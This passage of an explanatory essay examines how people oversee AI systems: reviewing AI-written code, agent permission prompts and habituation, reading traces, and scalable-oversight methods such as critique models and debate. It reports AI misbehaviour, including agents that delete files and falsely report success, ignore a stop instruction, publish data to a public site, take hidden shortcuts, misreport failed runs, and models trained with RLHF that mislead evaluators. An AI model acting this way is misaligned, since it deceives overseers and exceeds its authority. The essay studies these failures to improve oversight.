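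By July the new version was already in use in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which runs on millions of devices (Willison, 2026). Use on that scale would soon expose common crashes, but not a security hole that nobody had yet tried to exploit. Lockwood (2026) reports in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that there was still no stable release by 27 July. The number of open changes proposed by Bun's AI bot had also risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days, so the project was receiving changes faster than it could deal with them.

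A team in this position could plant faults in a copy of the new code to estimate what its tests and AI reviewers miss, as long as the faults include the kinds of subtle mistakes that models make.

### Do people still have to read the code?

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed what programmers have written in blogs and online discussions about reviewing AI-written code. Some programmers argue that human review is no longer necessary, because AI reviewers can do it or agents can check their own work. Others warn that developers who stop reviewing will gradually stop understanding their own software.

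Projects' actual review practices are hard to establish. In the open-source projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied, more than half of the AI-written changes merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes. But in 40.1% of AI-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had prompted the AI, compared with 21.5% for human-written changes. Whether AI-written code gets more or less independent review than human-written code depends on whether that developer counts as its author or as a reviewer.

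Reading code is most useful where tests are weak. A test can't reveal a requirement that nobody thought of, but a reader may notice that one is missing, for example if any user can edit any other user's profile. Someone who has read the code is also better prepared to fix it during an outage.

The volume of code is one reason to move effort to tests, requirements and design, but the move would make sense even if there were less code. A test can run again after every change, while a person would have to reread at least part of the program. Design can rule out some faults altogether, as Rust's compiler does with many memory errors. Precise requirements can also prevent mistakes. If the analyst had asked for an average that counted each patient once, the model might never have made its mistake.

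People can still read the most dangerous lines of a project like Bun, even though reading every line is no longer realistic. Rust lets programmers switch off some of its memory checks inside blocks marked "unsafe", and according to the Russian report, about 27,000 lines of the new Bun are in such blocks. At 400 lines an hour, one person could read them in about 68 hours. A careful reader would go more slowly and look at the surrounding code too, but even at 100 lines an hour, the unsafe blocks would take one person less than seven weeks of full-time work.

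People can also read a random sample of the rest. If a reviewer reads 300 randomly chosen functions and finds no faults, probably no more than about 1% of all the functions are faulty, assuming the reviewer misses nothing. If the reviewer misses half the faulty functions, the limit rises to about 2%. In a program with 20,000 functions, that could mean 400 faulty ones, so a clean sample is reassuring about the general quality of the code but not about any particular function.

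## Approving an AI agent's actions and reviewing its record

AI agents write code, handle email, make purchases and book travel. An agent that writes code also runs commands, reads files, installs software and sends data to other computers, and many of these actions never show up in the finished code. Someone who looks only at the finished code may not notice that the agent deleted a folder or copied a password while writing it.

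A person can check what an agent does at three points. Before the work starts, the agent may present a plan so the person can decide whether the approach makes sense. During the work, the agent may stop and ask the person to approve a single action, which is called a permission prompt. Afterwards, the person can read the trace, the record of the agent's steps. Suppose somebody asks an agent to free up space on a company's server. The plan might show that the agent intends to delete old backups, and a permission prompt might show that the deletion command names the wrong folder. The trace can show which folder the agent deleted, but too late to prevent the deletion.

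Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that 15 of 21 agent products asked users to approve actions while the agent was working.

### Phone permissions and browser warnings

People had been answering similar prompts on phones and browsers for years. In 2012, Android phones listed an app's permissions before installing it. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 in a laboratory. In each study, only 17% paid attention to the permissions. In the survey, 3% correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

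Browser warnings worked better. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past a third of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections, but 70% of Chrome's. So people do heed some security messages, though how often varies a great deal between warnings.

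A browser warns people when it detects something suspicious, but an agent's approval prompt often appears only because the action belongs to a broad type, such as running a command. Nearly all of these actions are harmless, and a programmer may see the same prompt dozens of times a day. This encourages habituation, a weakening response to something repeated. In a 2015 brain-imaging study, Anderson and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a security warning, but dropped less when the warning's appearance kept changing.

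Some people who work with agents notice this in themselves. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, put questions about permission prompts to 107 software practitioners. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate. (Reviewers of agents' code also approve more of it as they gain experience, as Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found, though the code may have improved.)

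### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how often people stop a dangerous action. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

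Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a model that decides whether to allow an action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The reported totals also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If both had checked every command, together they would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone.

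Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce this drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster or had different work to do. Even early on, testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands, so fatigue during a session can't explain most of the misses. Many testers may, however, have learned to click through prompts long before the study.

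Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results while making automatic review its default, so it had an interest in the outcome. Choosing commands that suited the classifier could have raised the 89%, but it would not explain why so few people refused a clearly dangerous command. The artificial setting is a more serious limitation, because the testers had none of their own files at risk and programmers working on their own projects may be more careful.

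Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. This comparison is also limited, because users chose their mode, a model graded the harm, and the flagged sessions may not represent the rest.

The experiment also lacks a false alarm rate, the share of safe commands that the testers refused. Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts in ordinary use. If the testers refused safe commands at that rate, their sensitivity (d′) was only about 0.8, so they were poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones. If they refused only one safe command in 1,000, their d′ was about 2, and they missed so many dangerous commands because they hardly ever refused anything. In the first case, better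 information about each command might help. In the second, people may already be able to recognise the danger if something makes them stop and look.

### A game full of threats

A browser game offers some evidence that people can recognise many dangerous commands when they are looking for them. Players had to approve or deny an AI agent's commands against the clock. According to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, written by the game's author, they made 409,000 decisions in more than 40,000 plays. The average player missed about a third of the threats, but some kinds were much easier to catch than others:

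| Kind of threat | Example | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Deleting everything on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting change to the system | Adding a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | Contacting an unknown server | 33.4% |
| Going beyond the task | Reading stored cloud passwords | 35.0% |

Players caught 88% of the obviously destructive commands, while Anthropic's testers caught 14% of commands that the company called clearly dangerous. The commands and the people were different, so the comparison is only suggestive. The players may have done better partly because they knew they were looking for threats, and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats. A programmer at work may go months without seeing one, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

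Some players caught threats by blocking almost everything. About 35% caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Players blocked a routine command that deletes old build files 45% of the time. At work, people who blocked this many safe commands would keep stopping the agent for no reason, and would soon be tempted to switch the prompts off.

Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users have at some point bypassed the checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer).

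### Why a command alone often cannot be judged

Players most often missed the threat in `npm run analyze`, which they approved 65% of the time. `npm run` executes whatever instructions the project has stored under the name that follows it. Here the name suggested an analysis of the project, but the instructions sent data to an outside server. Most players approved the command even though the game displayed these instructions just above the prompt. Players missed the three threats of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that sent data out or ran outside code.

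In real work, the approval prompt may not show the instructions that will run. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give the example of an agent that asks to build a program with the everyday command `cargo build`. If one of the program's components is malicious, the build can run a hidden script that reads the user's private login key. The prompt would show only `cargo build`, so the user would have to inspect every component first to judge the request properly.

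Whether a command is dangerous can also depend on the computer. In the game, players approved `cat ~/.zshrc` 46% of the time. This command displays a settings file that is harmless on many machines, but some programmers keep passwords there. A list of forbidden commands doesn't solve the problem either, because there are many ways to do the same damage. If a filter blocks the usual deletion command, an agent can delete a file with a line of Python.

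Someone who knows exactly what a command will do must still decide whether they want it done. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a project), and the agent tried to delete the copies on the shared server. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The user could easily say which copies they meant, but a prompt that contains only the command does not include that question.

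Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files and judged that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt contained too little information. Some reports had both problems. People don't publish reports about prompts that worked, so these figures can't show how often approval fails. They do show that some failures would have happened even if the user had read the prompt carefully.

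One remedy is to show people what a command did instead of asking them to predict it. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them. The user still has to approve access to a sensitive file before the agent reads it, because nobody can undo a leak.

### Plans and standing rules

Claude Code's users examine plans more closely than permission prompts, approving 97% of the prompts but rejecting 39% of the plans. Nearly all prompts concern harmless actions, so the high approval rate does not by itself prove that users are careless. Users may reject a plan because it is too complicated or solves the wrong problem, so the rejections do not prove that they are good at spotting danger.

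There are good reasons to expect better judgement of plans, though. A plan comes once per task rather than every few minutes, it is in ordinary language, and it concerns something the user knows about, namely what they want. What a plan cannot show is how the agent will react when something goes wrong. At Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. A user could sensibly have approved a plan to upload the report without imagining this. (Automatic review blocked it.)

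Users can also set rules in advance, such as never letting an agent spend money. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional background in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. A second group had a model review the actions. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing content, deleting content, and reading private information.

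The rules gave the weakest protection. In the group that wrote them, about 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead, compared with about 46% under the model's review and 40% when people judged every action. (These shares are calculated from the counts and differences Yan reports.) The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11, but they did not reliably save time once setup time was included.

The main reason is that people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. An "ask" rule puts off the decision until the agent is about to act, so it protects the person only if they answer well at that point. Participants in this group had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

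In Yan's experiment, people who judged each action did at least as well as the automatic reviewer, while Anthropic's testers did far worse than the classifier. The two experiments used different reviewers and different actions. Yan's participants also saw only 18 prompts, and they should have refused more than a third of the actions. People may review a short list with many problems adequately but do poorly when the list is long and problems are rare.

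In automatic review, another model usually receives the user's request and the proposed action, and blocks whatever looks dangerous or unauthorised. This doesn't depend on a person staying attentive. When Cursor introduced its own version, Gomes and McPeak argued for it on the grounds that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts. When the classifier let a dangerous action through in Anthropic's earlier tests, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

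### Careful with code, less careful with actions

In one survey, developers who said they reviewed an agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about both. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance.

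The 61% includes any developer who routinely approved even one of the survey's seven types of action without close review, so it is not a failure rate. Approving a familiar, harmless action without much thought is reasonable. Letting an agent read passwords or other sensitive files without close review is harder to defend, and 21% of developers often did so. The developers were volunteers and reported their own behavior.

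Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more freely, but the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code were more careful about several risky types of action, perhaps because the comparisons gave them something concrete to check.

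There is a more favourable way to see all this approving. People may be replacing one kind of supervision with another, letting the agent run but watching it and stepping in when needed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) supports this with records of how people use Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Over roughly the same range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

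This is evidence that experienced users have not simply stopped paying attention. But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that they intervene only slightly more often and still leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted. Part of the increase may also come from switching off approval prompts, because users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, but without prompts they can stop it only by interrupting.

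People mostly interrupt an agent for reasons other than danger. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason was to supply missing information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Someone watching for misunderstandings may catch them but still miss a deletion that takes less than a second.

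Sometimes interrupting an agent doesn't work. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and did not stop when she told it to.

### Reading the record afterwards

Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited what their agents did. One reason may be that traces take a long time to read. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes five agents that had to work out which two of the American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

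The agent's own summary is shorter but may be wrong. Zhong and colleagues collected reports of agents causing harm. Among the reports that recorded how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account in 11%. One agent erased a file and immediately reported that there had been no problems.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to make traces easier to check. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, people asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. Most often, the agent had failed to find the price for a child and had estimated it. Only half of the people whose agent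 did this noticed the error.

In the second study, people judged finished tasks using three kinds of summary. They caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so these figures are only a rough guide. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, but a reasonable process can still include an error such as a misread price.

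For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the list of requirements and assumptions and linked each item to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new people each judged four answers with the usual trace and four with the new display. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Usual trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
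| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

People caught the same number of wrong answers with either display, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. (The counts are calculated from the published percentages and averages.) They caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, though with so few people this could be chance.

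The change in confidence is more worrying. With the usual trace, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a supervisor could have picked out the doubtful verdicts for a second look. With the new display, that difference disappeared. The study is too small to settle the matter, but a plausible cause is the green tick that the display put beside each requirement the agent had met according to its own trace. If the trace was wrong, the tick was wrong too, but it looked like independent confirmation.

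The trace can still reveal faults that aren't visible in the result. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on its ordinary work. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The laboratory calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the flies, but the agent used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the scientists at first believed the agent had succeeded. They found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. The same shortcut could have given a badly wrong number with a different fly.

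Reconstructing every run this way would take too long, so the laboratory's lead researcher also looks for intermediate results that are quick to check. In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. Before trusting the labels, the researcher looks at a plot of the left and right front legs' movements. A walking fly alternates these legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If that pattern is missing, something has already gone wrong.

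The plot takes seconds to read, but it cannot reveal every mistake. Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB, another programming language used in laboratories, numbers them from one. An agent that moves data between the two without adjusting for this can attach every label one video frame too early or too late. The program will run without errors and the lines will still alternate, so somebody would have to compare a few of the labels with the video to find the mistake.

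## Judging work beyond the checker's own ability

A scientist can spot wrong labels by comparing a few of them with a video, but people also have to judge work they could not have done themselves, or could not do in the time they have. A manager who cannot program may have to accept or reject a program, and a skilled programmer may get ten minutes to judge an algorithm that took somebody else a day. Scalable oversight is the study of ways to supervise such work.

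Mistakes in these judgements can also affect future models, because developers train models partly on people's ratings. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's outputs, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Training then adjusts the first model so that its outputs score highly with the reward model. If raters regularly miss some kind of fault, training can reward outputs that have it.

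### How a wrong answer can earn a higher rating

Suppose a model writes two answers to a question about a long document, and ten people rate each answer from 1 to 10. The wrong answer is worded confidently and contains an invented quotation, while the right answer is worded with some doubt. Only three of the raters look anything up in the document.

| | Rating from the 7 who don't check | Rating from the 3 who check | Average |
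|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but confident | 8 | 2 | 6.2 |
| Right but hesitant | 5 | 8 | 5.9 |

The wrong answer gets the higher average score, although everyone who checked scored the right one six points higher. Hiring a thousand raters would not help if the same share checked. If a share p of raters check, the wrong answer averages 8 − 6p and the right one 5 + 3p, so the right answer scores higher only when more than a third of them check.

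An answer that was both right and confident would score even higher, with an 8 from every rater. Training therefore favours correct answers when the model can find them. The danger is greatest on hard questions, where making a wrong answer more convincing may be easier than finding the right one. If the model learned to invent quotations that only one rater in ten caught, the wrong answer's average would rise to 7.4.

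### Training that misled evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens when nobody is trying to make a model deceptive. In the reading task, 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was right. They could see a passage of about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words) and a model's argument for one of the answers. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

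| Task and source of the reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences of chatbot users | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The training hardly improved the models' accuracy. In the programming task, approvals rose by 14.3 percentage points and wrong verdicts by 14.4, so nearly all the extra approvals must have been for incorrect programs. In one version of the reading task, the evaluators ended up less accurate than chance.

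The evaluators worked at least as hard when checking the trained models. Those in the reading task used their full three minutes both before and after training, and those in the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained reading model invented more believable evidence and no longer switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which its wrong programs often passed. One program that passed an evaluator's tests failed almost three quarters of the benchmark's tests.

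Three minutes is not enough to read 3,700 words, so the reading results apply more to hurried raters than to careful ones. For the programming task, Wen and colleagues did not use human ratings as the reward. They rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The programming result is therefore a warning about weak automatic tests as well as about human raters. When the researchers rewarded correct outputs instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

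The models in this experiment had about 7 billion weights and are now very old. Developers can also depend less on raters by rewarding outputs that pass an automatic check. But an incomplete check can accept work that does not do what people wanted, as Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Researchers have proposed several ways to help raters instead. Most remain research projects, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

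### Critiques written by a model

A model can help a rater by listing possible faults, which the rater then accepts or dismisses. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tried this with summaries of stories and articles. They asked some people to write misleading summaries, each with a fault that was hard to notice, and asked other people to list everything wrong with the summaries. Half of these reviewers worked alone, and the other half saw eight critiques written by a model.

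Reviewers found the planted fault 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help, so even with help they missed it more than half the time. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 73% of the unaided reviewers' complaints valid, and 71% of the aided reviewers' complaints. Reviewers with help made more complaints, but the average complaint was not much worse. The number of valid complaints per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, which means the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

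OpenAI later trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. Other programmers from the same pool, with a median of five years' experience in Python, reviewed the code without help. They could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per piece.

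CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the programmers did. If anything, the test put the model at a disadvantage, because the people inserting the bugs had tried to choose ones that a critic sometimes missed. McAleese and colleagues think the programmers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because some did not know the software libraries involved. They expect some people could do better than the model.

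The model also invented bugs and complained about trivial problems much more often than people did. Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. OpenAI's researchers could adjust this balance with software that generated 28 candidate critiques, added a bonus to each one's quality score for every problem it listed, and picked the critique with the highest total. A larger bonus produced longer critiques, which caught more bugs and raised more false alarms, much as human checkers do when they use a lower criterion. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training.

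Programmers working with CriticGPT wrote reviews that were about as thorough as the model's own and contained fewer invented bugs. They started from the model's critique and often deleted comments, but less often added new ones.

That improvement depended on programmers who could recognise a false complaint. A manager who cannot program might be unable to tell an invented bug from a real one, and could send correct code back for repair. Training a critic has the same problem, because raters may reward a complaint that only sounds expert. OpenAI's planted bugs partly solved this, since each rater knew of at least one real fault that a good critique should mention.

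### Debate between models

A critic's complaints may go unanswered, whereas in a debate two models argue for different answers to a question and attack each other's arguments, and a human judge decides which is right. Researchers hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones, so that a judge who could not have found the right answer can still recognise it.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about a text that only the debaters and advisers could read, and were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Judges did better with debate and worse with consultancy when the debaters and advisers were people, who argued more skilfully than the AI models. This suggests that debate could become more useful as models get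 better at arguing. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also kept the text from the judges and found that they became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

Much of the benefit of debate may come from the debaters having text that the judge cannot see. A debater who has read a story can tell the judge facts from it that the judge could not otherwise learn. Someone judging a difficult proof, however, can usually see the whole proof but lacks the skill to follow it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that debate does not consistently beat letting judges answer alone when the judges have the same information as the debaters.

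In their own experiments, Carro and colleagues gave the debaters no hidden text. They recruited 507 people as judges across five experiments and asked them about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. The judges chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not change significantly after a consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%).

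The rise is real but modest, since guessing gives 50%. The people who saw debates also started about ten points lower than those who saw a consultancy, so they had more room to improve. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. Taking a weighted vote of several judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for people in the study.

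A model arguing for a false answer could also exploit the judge's weaknesses. Liu and colleagues tested this with debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In some debates, they rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's opinion. Each of 369 people judged one debate and could earn a bonus by identifying the culprit.

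The rewriting moved verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The experiment was too small to show which of the four tricks worked. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so bad rhetoric probably has a smaller effect on average. But training a model to win debates would select for effective rhetoric in a similar way.

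Early results from training are mixed. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 study in which debate training led to less cheating on the reward than a standard method did, and another in which debaters got better at mathematics but learned to exploit the judge. Debate also seems to work less well as the gap in ability grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a comparison of four kinds of oversight game, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but success fell in every game as the supervised system became stronger.

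These experiments provide little evidence about experts. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose people without expertise in the topics, and Liu and colleagues recruited participants through an online platform. Testing debate with specialists who are judging a new result in their own field, for example, would be much closer to its intended use. Of the people who tested these aids, the programmers who used CriticGPT came closest to professionals doing their normal work, but they reviewed short pieces of code instead of whole projects.

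Getting people to consider both sides may also be harder when they already trust the system. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies of people judging answers from an AI system known to be right most of the time. In one study, some participants first had to consider the system's arguments for both possible answers. The paper concludes that helping people judge such answers is difficult.

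### Splitting the work into parts

Some work is easier to judge in pieces. Suppose a model writes a report saying an old bridge can carry heavier lorries. Someone without engineering training can check that the model copied the measurements correctly and got the sums right, but only an engineer can judge whether the formula suits that type of bridge.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the same thing will happen with difficult research. Some parts will still require judgement, and experts will disagree about them. For example, they might have to decide how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether a different model is hiding its aims. Splitting the work helps as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. The paper leaves open how often that is true of AI safety research.

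Checking many parts also creates more chances for a false alarm. If a report has 20 sound parts and the checker wrongly rejects 5% of sound parts, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A fault may also lie between the parts, as interface faults do in programs. If several parts rest on the same mistaken assumption, approving all of them gives much less assurance than approving the same number of independent parts.

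There is little evidence on whether splitting work into parts helps people check it, and most of that evidence comes from work the checkers could have done themselves. Basili and Selby found that professionals caught more faults by reading programs piece by piece than by testing them, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' list of requirements and assumptions did not help people catch more of an agent's wrong answers. Splitting works best when no part needs human judgement, as in a machine-checked proof.

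### Using a model as the judge

A model could judge work that is too hard or too plentiful for people to check. The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing charts, and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six recent models met the standard the group expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people.

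Model judges have nevertheless beaten people at some tasks, as CriticGPT did with planted bugs and Anthropic's classifier did with dangerous commands. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges of debates about disputed factual claims were right 70.1% of the time. Models given human-like personas were right up to 78.5% of the time, but models without personas did no better than people.

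All of these cases had a definite fault or a known answer to find. There is no such answer when judging whether a research plan is good or a chart is clear, and a model that cannot tell a good chart from a cluttered one will probably both draw cluttered charts and approve them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes roughly this problem in a case where Claude Fable 5.1 designed a chart with too much information, despite having many examples of the group's style.

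A judge may therefore prefer its own work either because it favours its own output as such or because it cannot see what is better about the alternative. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tried to separate these causes by comparing each judge with a baseline from similarly capable models. On mathematics problems, this removed almost 99% of the apparent self-preference on average, which suggests that the judges had mostly been unsure which answer was right. On a multiple-choice exam, however, 7 of the 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

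Not all models favour themselves. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that 8 favoured their own outputs, 9 marked them down and 3 showed no measurable bias. However, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that on medical questions every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did.

Some obvious remedies did little in that study. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names offers little protection. Taking away the scoring guide left the bias in place for seven of the eight judges. Judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family by about as much as their own answers, so adding a second judge from the same family does not avoid the problem. A judge from another developer might avoid it, but could still have the same gaps in knowledge.

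### When checking is easier than doing

Many researchers hope that people can supervise work they could not do themselves, because checking is often easier than doing. For example, it is easier to check a path through a maze than to find one. Saunders and colleagues write that "Recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them". In one of their tests, a model had to put a long list of words in alphabetical order. Sorting the list takes some effort, but anybody can confirm that two neighbouring words are in the wrong order once someone points them out.

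That one complaint proves the list is wrong, but proving the list right requires checking every neighbouring pair and making sure no word is missing. A list is short enough for this, but a large program may behave wrongly in cases nobody has thought of, so a critic's failure to find a fault is much weaker evidence than a fault it can demonstrate. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could recognise a flawed answer without being able to explain the flaw, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models.

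Sometimes the checker needs nearly the same knowledge as whoever did the work. In one of Epoch AI's tests, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader would have to suspect the limit and check the experiment's setup to catch this, and someone who knew to do that would probably have set the limit correctly.

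Even an easy check can fail if the person carrying it out makes a mistake. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a person who tests a claim by questioning a model. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim pass and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Suppose these rates are 30% and 10%. A false claim then passes one question at most 40% of the time, and three questions at most 0.4³, or 6.4%, of the time. The 6.4% figure requires the 40% limit to hold for every question, whatever the model has answered before. If the model's answers can steer the person towards questions that the false claim will pass, asking three questions may be hardly better than asking one.

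## Designing human oversight and testing that it works

Before people start checking an AI system, a hospital has to name the faults that matter, work out which of them a person could detect, limit the amount of checking, and give the overseers enough time and authority to step in. Then it has to measure what they catch. The order matters because time and training don't help a person find a fault that leaves no sign on the screen.

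### Which faults a person could detect

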